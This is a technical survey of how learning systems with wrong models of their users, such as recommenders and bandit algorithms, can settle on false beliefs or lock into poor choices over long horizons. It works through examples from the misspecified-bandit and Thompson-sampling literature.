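# Learning systems with wrong models of their users: how the errors persist over long horizons, and what can be guaranteed

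## How a learner's model of its users can be wrong

Recommender systems, chatbots and household robots learn from the people who use them. A video service, for example, records which films each subscriber finishes and uses that record to choose its next suggestions. This requires an assumption about how people behave, such as that they finish the films they like, or that a subscriber who liked thrillers in March will like them in June. Such assumptions are simplifications, and some are false. The harm is usually small over a week but can add up over years, because more data do not always correct a false assumption and sometimes entrench it, and because the system's own suggestions determine which data it gets. Economists and statisticians study this problem as learning with a misspecified model. Computer scientists encounter it in recommender systems and in attempts to infer people's preferences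 from their behaviour.

### The basic terms

A *learner* is a system, such as the video service's suggestion algorithm, that acts towards users, observes their responses and updates its beliefs about them. Its *user model* is its assumption about how users' behaviour depends on what the learner shows them, what they want and what has happened before. A simple user model might be that a particular subscriber finishes 60% of thrillers and 20% of documentaries.

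*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a platform that holds a finite list of such models, called its *hypothesis class*. For the video service, the list might contain every pairing of a finishing rate for thrillers with one for documentaries, in steps of ten percentage points. The learner's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each model on the list. After each response, the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model had given to the response, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This raises the probability of models that predicted the response well relative to the others. A model that is not on the list has probability zero, and multiplication cannot raise it.

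A learner is *misspecified* when its hypothesis class does not contain the truth. For example, if every hypothesis assumes that a subscriber watches documentaries at a fixed rate, none can describe a subscriber who watches them only on Sundays. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, count a model as true only if it correctly predicts the response to every action available to the learner. By this definition, a model that is right about thrillers but wrong about documentaries is wrong, even if the service never shows a documentary.

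Much of the theory concerns *bandits*, repeated choices among options in which the learner sees the result only of the option it picked. (The name comes from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines.) A news site that shows a visitor one headline finds out whether the visitor clicks on it, and finds out nothing about the headlines it held back. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) measures performance by *regret*, the total reward lost by a given time compared with always taking the best option:

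R(T) = T × b − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Here T is the *horizon*, the number of rounds the system runs, b is the average reward of the best option, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the average rewards of the options the learner chose. If the best headline has a 50% click rate and the site shows one with a 40% click rate for 1,000 visits, its regret is 100 clicks.

Some learners also plan ahead, using a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each further round of delay. A click a hundred rounds ahead counts for 0.37 of a click now if γ = 0.99, while at γ = 0.5 a click only ten rounds ahead counts for a thousandth. The right value depends on the setting. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) interprets γ as the probability that a listener keeps using the app from one day to the next. If that probability is 0.99, the average listener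 stays for 100 days, and the planning covers months. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Objectives for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2023) reports its best purchase predictions at γ = 0.5, on data with only short sequences per user. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives users a discount factor too, which affects whether they have the foresight to steer an algorithm towards their interests.

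### What data cure and what they do not

A learner's belief can be wrong because of ordinary estimation error rather than misspecification. If a headline has a true click rate of 50%, the observed rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points after 100 showings and by about half a point after 10,000. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

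*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* bounds the regret of a simple algorithm that tries two headlines N times each, then shows whichever did better for the rest of T rounds. The trial loses at most N clicks. The site may then pick the worse headline, but only if the two were close, so each later round loses at most on the order of √(log T / N) clicks. A longer trial raises the first bound and lowers the second. Setting N near T^(2/3) balances them, and total regret then grows no faster than about T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the average loss per round goes to zero as T grows. The proof requires each headline to have a fixed click rate, but that rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so the learner can arrive at the true rate whatever it is.

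Things go differently when the learner cannot believe the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where a Bayesian belief ends up in that case. Suppose that responses y arrive independently from a true distribution p, and that nothing the learner does affects them. The distance of a model m from the truth is its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

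K(m) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / m(y) ),

where the sum runs over the possible responses. In words, K(m) is the average amount per observation by which the true distribution outperforms the model at predicting the data, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero for a model that matches the truth and positive for any other. Berk proved that as data accumulate, the belief concentrates on the models in the hypothesis class with the smallest K, a link with the divergence that Berk noted at the time, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). If the class contains the truth, the belief finds it. If not, the belief settles just as firmly on the *best-fitting wrong model*.

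For two models with equal starting probabilities, a formula in Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, reduces after t observations to

ln(odds of m₁ against m₂) ≈ t × (K(m₂) − K(m₁)).

Suppose a recommender allows an item only two possible click rates, 0.2 and 0.6, and the true rate is 0.5. Then

K(0.2) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223

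K(0.6) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

The difference is 0.203 per observation, so after 100 observations the expected log-odds are 20.3, which means odds of roughly 600 million to one in favour of 0.6, a false rate. Counting clicks gives the same answer. Each click multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each missed click multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2, so fifty of each multiply them by 1.5 to the power of 50. In about one run in a hundred, the item gets 38 clicks or fewer, and the odds then favour 0.2. With a longer record this almost never happens, and the learner assigns even more probability to 0.6.

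The error reduces clicks once the learner has to choose between items. Suppose a second item has a click rate of 0.55, which the learner estimates correctly. The learner will keep showing the first item, because it estimates that item's rate at 0.6 when the true rate is 0.5. It loses an average of 0.05 clicks per round, which adds up to 50 clicks after a thousand rounds and 50,000 after a million. Regret that grows in proportion to time like this is called *linear regret*, and the average loss per round never goes to zero.

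The best-fitting model also need not be the one whose rate is closest to the true rate. If the true rate were 0.39, it would be nearer to 0.2 than to 0.6, yet the model with rate 0.6 would have the smaller divergence. The divergence measures how well a model predicts the record, regardless of what the learner will use the belief for. There can also be more than one best-fitting model. At a true rate of about 0.387 the two models tie, the log-odds wander without drift, and the belief never settles. Berk's theorem allows for several closest models and for a belief that does not converge to any one of them.

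All of this can also happen in programs that don't apply Bayes' rule. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, point out that minimising the divergence is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss, a standard training objective for classifiers. A neural network that learns to predict clicks this way therefore moves toward the same best-fitting wrong model. A more flexible hypothesis class helps only to the extent that it includes a model closer to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the same concentration occurs even in hypothesis classes with infinitely many dimensions.

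The condition that the learner does not influence its data matters more, because most systems that deal with users violate it. Esponda and colleagues extend the theorem to learners that act. The divergence is then averaged over the learner's actions, weighted by how often it has taken each. The best-fitting model therefore depends on what the learner has been showing people, which in turn depends on which model it believes. Economists call a steady state of this loop a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

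### Three senses in which an error cannot be detected

Researchers often write that a misspecified learner "cannot detect" its mistake. The phrase covers three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the click-rate example the error is *unrepresentable*. The learner cannot express a rate of 0.5, but an engineer who compared its forecasts with the record would catch the mistake. Over 1,000 showings, a rate of 0.6 implies about 600 clicks, give or take 15, while the record would show about 500. Bayes' rule never makes that comparison because it weighs the listed models only against each other, and the ratio of 600 million to one is between two false models. The outside check also has a weakness, because someone has to think of the alternatives. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent that changes its model when a competitor fits the data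 better. In one example, the agent keeps its original model when facing either of two competitors separately but abandons it when facing both, because whatever the agent does, at least one of them fits better.

Even a perfect check of the record cannot reveal a *self-confirming* error. Suppose the video service wrongly believes that a subscriber dislikes documentaries, and so never offers one. The record then contains only thrillers, and the predictions about thrillers come true. Dai and colleagues note that a platform observes engagement only with the content it recommends. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) builds this into its definition of equilibrium: a player judges an untried action by the beliefs it formed under the action it does take. An error of this kind does not require misspecification. If the truth is in the hypothesis class, gathering different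 data, here by offering a documentary, may be enough to correct the error, whereas a misspecified learner can stay wrong however long it experiments. Older work on bandits, which *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) discusses, found that a learner may do best to stop experimenting when experiments mean giving up reward, and so keep a false belief.

Different data cannot correct an *unidentifiable* error, where two user models predict the same behaviour in every situation and differ only on what the user wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a user model into a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They show that even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every reward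 function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour. A subscriber who opens every angry headline may want angry headlines and choose well, may want to avoid them and reliably choose the worst option, or may have no wants and click by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is an argument that a learner cannot rule out the second and third stories just by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that the reflex story is among the simplest of all, while the story with opposite wants is about as simple as the reasonable one. They concede that the argument depends on the choice of programming language, and nobody has a precise account of which languages are reasonable. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who hopes that simplicity will pick out the reasonable story. Armstrong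 and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about people that do not come from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree on when somebody is acting irrationally. Asking users directly does not remove the need for such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and the learner has to assume something about how answers relate to wants.

### Four assumptions that often fail

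The assumptions that designers make about users are few, and four of them go wrong most often.

A learner can be wrong to assume that behaviour shows what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine this assumption in the user models behind online platforms, which treat longer use as a sign of greater satisfaction. But people also stay because something is hard to put down. In their model, even a platform that aims only for its users' well-being cannot use behaviour within a session to distinguish these cases, so it cannot identify the error from those data.

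Many systems also assume that tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) finds this assumption in matrix factorization, a classic method that predicts the missing entries in a table of users' ratings as though the table never changed, and in many of its neural-network successors. Bandit recommenders that describe each user by a constant list of numbers make the same assumption. Some methods, however, let ratings drift over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also finds the assumption in AI assistants that take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target. A failed forecast can reveal that something has changed, but the cause is harder to establish. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three explanations that are hard to tell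 apart once a system learns repeatedly from its users: the system has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

The *exogeneity assumption* is that a user's response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen and colleagues give the example of a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but doesn't click on it, because a click would bring many similar posts. The platform records a lack of interest. Its model may keep predicting this user well while the same algorithm runs, then fail under a new one.

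Finally, designers assume that people err in a known way. The standard model is the *Boltzmann-rational* chooser, who picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). A higher β means the person picks the better option more reliably. If two films are worth 1 and 0 to a viewer, the viewer picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. This chooser makes random mistakes but never picks the worse film more often than the better one. Real people do, because of short-sightedness, optimism and many other biases. If autoplay leads a viewer to watch the worse film seven times in ten, a learner using this model will infer that the viewer values it more.

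How much damage this does depends on the shape of the bias. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small divergence between a person and the assumed model in every situation can still give the learner a very wrong estimate of what that person wants. The proof places the bias at exactly the actions in the data, which would be an unlikely coincidence. They also prove that if, roughly, raising the value of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it, the expected squared error in the inferred wants is at most a constant times the average divergence between person and model. Under that condition, a more accurate model of the person guarantees a tighter bound on the error. In their simulations, and with data from real people playing a lunar-landing game, small divergences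 did lead to small errors. But Hong and colleagues set unidentifiable errors aside by assuming that anyone who knew how the person really chooses could infer a single set of wants from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty remains, because behaviour alone does not reveal how the person really chooses.

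## A recommender that never tries the item it misjudges

A video service that never offers a subscriber documentaries cannot find out that it has misjudged the subscriber's interest in them. Large recommenders face this problem across most of their catalogue, because they have too many items to try each one often. They therefore predict an item's reward from features such as genre, length and age, which lets them learn about rarely shown items from frequently shown ones. This saves a lot of time when the prediction model is right, but if the model is wrong about an item, it can stop the recommender from ever trying that item.

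### Predicting rewards from features

In a *linear bandit*, each item has a known list of d numbers, its features, and the learner assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

expected reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The weights are the same for every item, so the learner estimates only d numbers. Without features, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee over N items grows roughly as √(NT). A good linear algorithm achieves about d√T regardless of N. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, note that news recommenders typically have hundreds of features and a hundred to a thousand times as many articles. With 200 features and 200,000 articles, using features cuts the bound by more than half.

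The standard algorithm, LinUCB (some papers call it OFUL), is optimistic. In each round it fits the weights to the record by least squares and works out a range of weights consistent with the record. It then shows the item with the highest predicted reward under any weights in that range. This favors items with uncertain predictions, and the range narrows as data accumulate.

This can go wrong with only two items. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for item 1 and 2 for item 2, and the true average rewards are −0.8 and −0.5. (Rewards can be negative if, say, the service counts skips against an item.) Item 2 is better by 0.3. The learner's model predicts w for item 1 and 2w for item 2, and no single weight w gives both true values. Once the learner has shown item 1 for a while, a weight of −0.8 fits its record perfectly and predicts −1.6 for item 2. Optimism helps only while the plausible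 range includes a positive weight, because 2w exceeds w only when w is positive. After the range drops below zero, LinUCB shows item 1 in every round and loses 0.3 each time, or 300,000 over a million rounds.

Ghosh and colleagues prove linear regret for a similar example by assuming that the learner starts with a long run of item 1. With the numbers here, the learner ends up on item 1 from any start. Data on item 2 alone fit a weight of −0.25, which predicts −0.25 for item 1 and −0.5 for item 2, so item 1 looks better. Any mixture of data on the two items gives a weight between −0.8 and −0.25, which also favors item 1. More data on item 2 therefore don't help, but a better model would. Adding a constant, so that the prediction is −1.1 + 0.3x, fits both items exactly. But that model has two parameters for two items, so the features no longer reduce the number of values to learn.

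### Why a fast learner must neglect some items

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a result that applies well beyond LinUCB. For any algorithm whose expected regret is about d√T on every linear problem, there is a problem that differs from a linear one in the reward of a single item and on which the algorithm's regret grows linearly with T.

Let T be a million, and start with a truly linear problem with about √T items, of which one is good and 1,000 are poor. Each showing of a poor item adds nearly 1 to regret, so regret is almost the same as the number of times the algorithm shows a poor item. Because the algorithm is fast, this number is small, say 5,000 on average. Those showings are split among 1,000 poor items, so at least one of them is shown no more than five times on average. With a longer horizon, the number of these showings and the number of items both grow as √T, so the bound stays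 at five.

A quantity that cannot be negative exceeds three times its average at most a third of the time. So the neglected item gets no more than 15 showings in at least two-thirds of runs, and the poor items together get no more than 15,000 in at least two-thirds of runs. Both limits hold at once in at least a third of runs.

If the neglected item's true reward were instead the highest of all, the algorithm could learn this only from those 15 or fewer showings. The higher reward would make the old results less likely, but by a factor that does not depend on T. So with some fixed probability, the algorithm would get the same results and make the same choices as before. It would then show the old favourite at least 985,000 times, each time losing the difference in true reward between the old favourite and the new best item.

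The theorem guarantees that the loss grows in proportion to time, but the growth can be very slow because the fixed probability can be tiny. For example, if the change raises the item's click rate from 10% to 90%, fifteen misses in a row become about 200 trillion times less likely. LinUCB's loss of 0.3 per round in the two-item example is much worse, because there the features rule out the better item even without an unlucky run of misses. The theorem is also limited because its proof requires a catalogue that grows with the horizon T. If the catalogue stays at 1,001 items while T increases, even a fast algorithm can try each item more and more times.

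A method that doesn't use features would find the raised item, because it keeps trying each item until that item's own record rules it out. Its regret is on the order of √(NT), about 32,000 here, even when the world really is linear and the fast algorithm would have lost only 5,000.

### How the loss grows with the size of the error

The theorem allows the model to be badly wrong about one item. A designer might hope instead that it is slightly wrong about all of them. Let ε be the largest error, over all items, that remains when the weights are as good as possible. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm whose regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most about

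d√T + ε√d × T.

The d√T term is the usual loss from learning the weights, and the other term is the loss from misspecification. With 16 features and an error of 0.05, these are 16√T and 0.2T. They are equal after 6,400 rounds, and after a million rounds they are 16,000 and 200,000. In general, the misspecification term overtakes the learning term after d/ε² rounds, so halving the error delays this to round 25,600 but does not prevent it.

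The bound assumes that the catalogue and the expected rewards stay fixed, and that no two items' expected rewards differ by more than 1. The noise must be independent from round to round and no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with variance 1. Users whose tastes drift, or who react to the algorithm, violate these assumptions.

The factor √d comes from how the algorithm generalises. It shows a small, carefully chosen set of items, fits the weights, drops every item with a clearly low prediction, and repeats with twice as much data. Errors on the tested items distort the weights, and these distortions can add up in the prediction for an untested item. Even without noise, an error of ε can become ε(1 + √(2d)), or 0.33 for the numbers above. Lattimore and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning doesn't magnify errors this way, because it is judged on average accuracy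 over items drawn in the same way as the training data. A recommender also needs to be right about the best item, which may be unlike anything in its record.

No algorithm can avoid the linear term while the catalogue is about as large as the number of rounds. Suppose every item has reward 0 except one, which has reward ε. Setting all weights to zero gives predictions within ε of the truth, so the features need not reveal which item is the good one. The learner has to try items one by one, and on average it goes through half the catalogue before finding the good one, losing ε per round. Lattimore and colleagues show that the hidden reward can be larger when there are many features, up to ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln k)) for k items. With 10,000 items this exceeds ε only if there are more than about 75 features, so their lower bound does not show that the factor √d is necessary for 16 features. The lower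 bound also stops growing once the learner has had time to try about half the items.

LinUCB does not have this protection in a *contextual bandit*, where the features can describe the user as well as the item and can change from round to round. In an example from Lattimore and colleagues, the true weights are ½ and −½. During the first half of the run, the learner has only one item to show each round, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The linear model with the true weights predicts rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but these predictions are off by ε, so the actual rewards have the opposite signs and the learner settles on weights close to −½ and ½. In the second half, it chooses between an item with features (2, 1), which is worth ½, and an item worth nothing. It predicts about −½ for the better item and never shows it. It therefore loses ½ per round for half the run, however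 small ε is, provided the run is long enough. Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding an allowance for model error to each prediction, but the designer has to know ε to set the allowance.

### Testing the model and adapting to its error

Showing item 2 a few times would expose the mistake in the two-item example, because the average reward would be about −0.5 rather than the −1.6 predicted from item 1's record. Ghosh and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm. It shows d + 1 items k times each, fits the weights to d of them, and predicts the reward of the remaining one. If the range around the prediction overlaps the range around the observed average, the algorithm uses LinUCB from then on. Otherwise it discards the features and uses UCB, an optimistic method that estimates each item's reward only from that item's record.

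Ghosh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Yahoo data set in which people had rated search results from 0 to 4. They grouped 20,000 results into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an item with 50 features. The average rating was 1.13, and the best linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by as much as 0.67. With 70 showings per test item, the algorithm detected the problem and switched to UCB, but only after 3,570 high-regret rounds of testing. With 10 showings, the ranges were too wide to separate, so the algorithm accepted the linear model and incurred LinUCB's high regret.

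Because the algorithm decides only once, a wrong acceptance is permanent, so the bound on its expected regret still includes a linear term multiplied by the probability of that mistake. The method also relies on the model being wrong about most items. If only one item out of 500 departs from the linear pattern, a test of 51 items will miss it about nine times in ten, and everything the algorithm tests will look linear. Testing the whole catalogue would find the odd item but lose the speed that was the reason for using features. The neglected-item theorem rules out both keeping that speed and reliably finding the item.

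In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) run several copies of one algorithm, each tuned to a different error level, and a master algorithm learns from the rewards which copy to follow. A million rounds require 13 copies. The combination achieves the bound d√T + ε√d × T without knowing the true error level ε. This is useful because ε seems impossible to estimate from the record, since it depends on the rewards of items the learner has not shown.

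Foster and colleagues also replace the worst error with the root mean square, over rounds, of the largest error among the items on offer. If the model is off by 0.5 in one round out of a hundred and exact in the others, ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The linear term remains, but with a smaller coefficient. Some other methods need no model of rewards, but their guarantees compare the learner with the best policy on a given list, and that policy may be poor.

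The linear term disappears if the error shrinks quickly enough. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) studies items whose availability changes over time in a correlated way. Its algorithm replaces the changing sets of items with an estimated average set. This deliberately makes the model slightly wrong, but unlike a fixed error in a model of users, the error shrinks as data come in, and total regret still grows only about as √T.

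### Errors that do no harm

The uniform error ε treats a mistake about a terrible item as seriously as a mistake about the best one. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead let the permitted error grow with an item's distance from the best:

|predicted reward − true reward| ≤ ρ × (best reward − true reward), with ρ less than 1.

This condition is called *gap-adjusted misspecification*. Suppose the items with features 1 and 2 have true rewards of 0.2 and 0.5. A weight of 0.25 predicts item 2's reward exactly and is off by 0.05 for item 1. Item 1's reward is 0.3 below the best, so ρ is 0.05/0.3, or 1/6. The earlier rewards of −0.8 and −0.5 fail the condition because predicting item 2's reward exactly requires a weight of −0.25, which is off by 0.55 for item 1, whose reward is only 0.3 below the best.

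To prove that such errors are tolerable, let r be the true loss from showing an item and g the loss according to the best-fitting weights. The model is exact for the best item and off by at most ρr for the item shown, so r ≤ g + ρr, which gives r ≤ g/(1 − ρ). The usual analysis of LinUCB limits the sum of the g's to about √T, so the true losses also add up to at most about √T, even though the model is wrong.

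This guarantee allows only small errors. For LinUCB, Liu, Yin and Wang require ρ to be below roughly 1/(8d√(ln T)). They point out that 1/√(ln T) is still about 0.19 at a trillion rounds, but with 16 features the full bound at that length is only about 0.0015. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) improves on this with a version of the elimination algorithm that tolerates a ρ on the order of 1/√d, however long the run. Its regret still grows only about as √T, or logarithmically if the best item beats all others by a fixed margin. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) derives logarithmic regret from a similar condition.

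None of this helps with the neglected item. The condition implies that the model, with its best weights, ranks the best item first, but in the construction by Ghosh and colleagues the best item is the one the model gets wrong. A designer also can't check the condition beforehand without already knowing which item is best.

### When repeated runs disagree

Researchers also use data from bandit algorithms to draw conclusions, such as which health app messages work. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show how a wrong model can undermine these conclusions. In their simulation, each round has a context of −4 or 1, with equal probability, and the learner chooses between two actions. One action has an average reward of ½ and the other 1/12, whatever the context. The learner, LinUCB, assumes that each action's reward is a weight times the context, with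 no constant. Guo and Xu ran it 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, giving each action at least a 1% chance of being chosen in every round. Across runs, the final weights clustered around two separate values, and so did the probability of choosing an action in context −4.

The split follows from the weight the learner fits. If the learner mostly takes the better action in context 1, it fits a weight near ½ and predicts about −2 for that action in context −4, so it takes the worse action there. If it mostly takes the better action in context −4, it fits a weight near −1/8, so the worse action looks better in context 1. Both patterns sustain themselves, and in both the learner takes the worse action about half the time. The forced 1% of tries does not break either pattern, because the other 99% of the data dominate the fit.

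Two teams that ran this experiment could therefore reach different conclusions, and the usual confidence intervals, which assume normally distributed errors, would be wrong. Guo and Xu prove that valid intervals are possible under three main conditions. The probabilities of choosing each action must settle down over time. Every action must keep some minimum probability in every context. The analyst must also weight each observation by one over the probability of the action taken, so that rare actions count for more. The probabilities tend to settle under rules that respond smoothly to the estimates or ignore the context, but they may not under LinUCB, which switches abruptly. Keeping a minimum probability for every action also makes regret grow linearly, although the slope can be small, because the learner keeps taking inferior actions some fixed share of the time.

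An algorithm that uses no features can also neglect the best item. In an ordinary bandit, the lowest achievable expected regret grows as the logarithm of the horizon T, and algorithms that achieve it explore very little. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that even if every assumption is true, such an algorithm's regret exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x, for large x up to a fraction of T. About one run in 10,000 therefore has regret above 10,000. The most likely cause is a few below-average results when the algorithm first tries the best item, after which it rarely shows that item again.

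Wrong assumptions about the noise make these failures more common. Fan and Glynn examine an algorithm built for normally distributed rewards with a known variance. If the best item's rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes, expected regret can grow as a power of T, and the power approaches 1 as the true variance increases. Rewards that come in streaks have a similar effect, and a user whose moods last for several sessions might produce them. The remedy is to explore more than is theoretically optimal. When the assumptions hold, doubling the exploration reduces the probability of a loss above x from about 1/x to about 1/x², so the probability of a loss above 10,000 falls to about one in a hundred million. Average regret rises, but the algorithm can tolerate some error in the assumed variance.

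## A learner choosing between two wrong models of the user

In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the learner draws one user model at random each round, with the probability it currently gives that model. It takes the option that would be best if the model were true, observes the result and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A learner that is 80% sure of one model acts on it in 80% of rounds and on the alternatives in the rest. It therefore explores less as it becomes surer, without a set schedule. When the hypothesis class contains the true model, regret typically grows only as the logarithm of the horizon. Dai and colleagues analyze the case where the class consists of two models and both are wrong.

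### How evidence moves the belief

Suppose a music app opens each day with either familiar or new songs and receives a score based on the listener's response. Each score is the true average score for that option plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The app considers two models of the listener. The *habit model* predicts a higher score for familiar songs, and the *novelty model* predicts a higher score for new ones.

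The belief is easiest to follow through its log-odds, ln(probability of the habit model / probability of the novelty model). Every score adds a number to the log-odds, positive if the habit model predicted that score better and negative if the novelty model did. The average addition when the app plays option i is the *drift* under that option:

Δᵢ = Kᵢ(novelty) − Kᵢ(habit)

Here Kᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model from the truth, for scores of option i only. With unit-variance noise it is half the squared error of the predicted average, so

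Δᵢ = ½ [ (gᵢ − nᵢ)² − (gᵢ − hᵢ)² ],

where gᵢ is the true average, nᵢ the novelty model's prediction and hᵢ the habit model's. If the app gives the habit model probability π, it plays familiar songs with probability π, and the log-odds move on average by πΔ(familiar) + (1 − π)Δ(new).

The signs of the two drifts determine the long-run outcome:

| Regime | Drift under familiar songs | Drift under new songs | Belief | Options played | Average regret per round |
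|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | positive | negative | settles on one model, and chance decides which | eventually almost only the option which that model ranks first | zero or the full gap between the options |
| Uniform dominance | same sign as for new songs | same sign as for familiar songs | settles on the model that fits better under both options | eventually almost only the option which that model ranks first | zero or the full gap |
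| Self-defeating | negative | positive | never settles | both, in fixed long-run shares | the worse option's share times the gap |

If both models rank the same option first, the app plays it in every round. The data then do not depend on the belief, so Berk's theorem applies directly.

### Lock-in

Suppose the true averages are 0.6 for familiar songs and 0.9 for new ones. The habit model predicts 0.6 and 0, and the novelty model predicts 0 and 1. The drifts are

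Δ(familiar) = ½ (0.6² − 0²) = 0.18

Δ(new) = ½ (0.1² − 0.9²) = −0.40

Each model tends to gain probability when the app plays the option that model ranks first. The habit model's probability has zero average drift at 0.40/0.58, or about 69%. It tends to rise above that point and fall below it, although chance can move it across in either direction. Dai and colleagues prove that it converges to either 0 or 1, and that the chance of each outcome depends on where it starts.

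There is no simple formula for that probability. The 69% figure in an appendix to the paper is the tipping point rather than the probability, and a higher tipping point makes the habit model less likely to win. Treating the steps as continuous motion gives a better estimate. By this estimate, an app that starts from even odds settles on the habit model in about 35% of runs. In those runs it eventually plays almost nothing but familiar songs and loses 0.3 per round, or about 300,000 over a million rounds.

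Random exploration does not prevent this because it becomes rare too quickly. After 50 plays of familiar songs with average luck, the log-odds have risen by 9, which puts the odds at about 8,000 to one. The app then tries a new song about once in 8,000 rounds. Each trial lowers the log-odds by an average of 0.4, while 8,000 rounds of familiar songs raise them by 1,440. Nothing in the record looks wrong, because the habit model predicts the average score for familiar songs exactly.

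A designer could force the app to play new songs in some share q of rounds. The average drift would then be 0.18(1 − q) − 0.40q, which stays positive until q reaches about 31%. Forcing new songs in even 20% of rounds would therefore leave the habit model ahead.

Adding a true model, with predictions 0.6 and 0.9, solves the problem without forced trials. Scores for familiar songs don't distinguish the true model from the habit model, so their relative odds stay the same while the app plays only those songs. The app therefore keeps drawing the true model at a steady rate, and each draw leads it to play new songs. Each new song's score raises the log-odds of the true model over the habit model by 0.405 on average.

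### Endless switching

Now suppose the true averages are 0.3 for familiar songs and 0.5 for new ones. The habit model predicts 0.8 and 0.5, and the novelty model predicts 0.2 and 0.9. The drifts are

Δ(familiar) = ½ (0.1² − 0.5²) = −0.12

Δ(new) = ½ (0.4² − 0²) = +0.08

Each model overestimates the option it ranks first. When the app acts on the habit model, familiar songs do worse than the model predicts, and the belief moves towards the novelty model. New songs then do worse than that model predicts, and the belief moves back. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief keeps moving over the whole range from 0 to 1 forever, although the share of time it spends in each part of the range settles down.

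Since the log-odds neither rise nor fall indefinitely, the drift must average zero. If α is the long-run share of familiar songs,

−0.12α + 0.08(1 − α) = 0,

so α = 0.4. The app plays the worse option 40% of the time and loses 0.2 each time, an average of 0.08 per round. This agrees with the regret formula in the paper, once its labels for the better and worse options are swapped. A million rounds cost 80,000, and more data do not reduce the rate.

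The belief is often far from 40%. In a continuous approximation, the probability of the habit model is above 90% about a tenth of the time and below 10% about a fifth of the time. Someone who inspected the app at one of those moments could mistake a temporary swing for a settled conclusion.

A different decision rule would not necessarily help. Suppose the app always played the option with the higher expected score under its current belief. It would play familiar songs whenever the habit model had a probability above 70%, and new songs otherwise. The drifts would push the belief back towards 70% from both sides. They could balance only if familiar songs again made up 40% of plays, so the loss would be the same.

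The switching app's error is easier to find than the locked-in app's, because familiar songs average about 0.3 in the switching app's record while the habit model predicts 0.8. Dai and colleagues suggest calculating the drifts to find out which regime applies, which requires estimates of both true averages. The switching app collects data on both options, but the locked-in app has almost stopped collecting data on the option it neglects. The diagnosis is therefore hardest for the locked-in app, although it would be most useful there.

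### A better fit can give worse advice

Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever option the app plays, so early luck doesn't matter in the long run. In one simulation by Dai and colleagues, the true averages are 0.7 and −0.7, and the two models predict (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The drift is 1.4 under either option, and the learner settles on the model that ranks the better option first.

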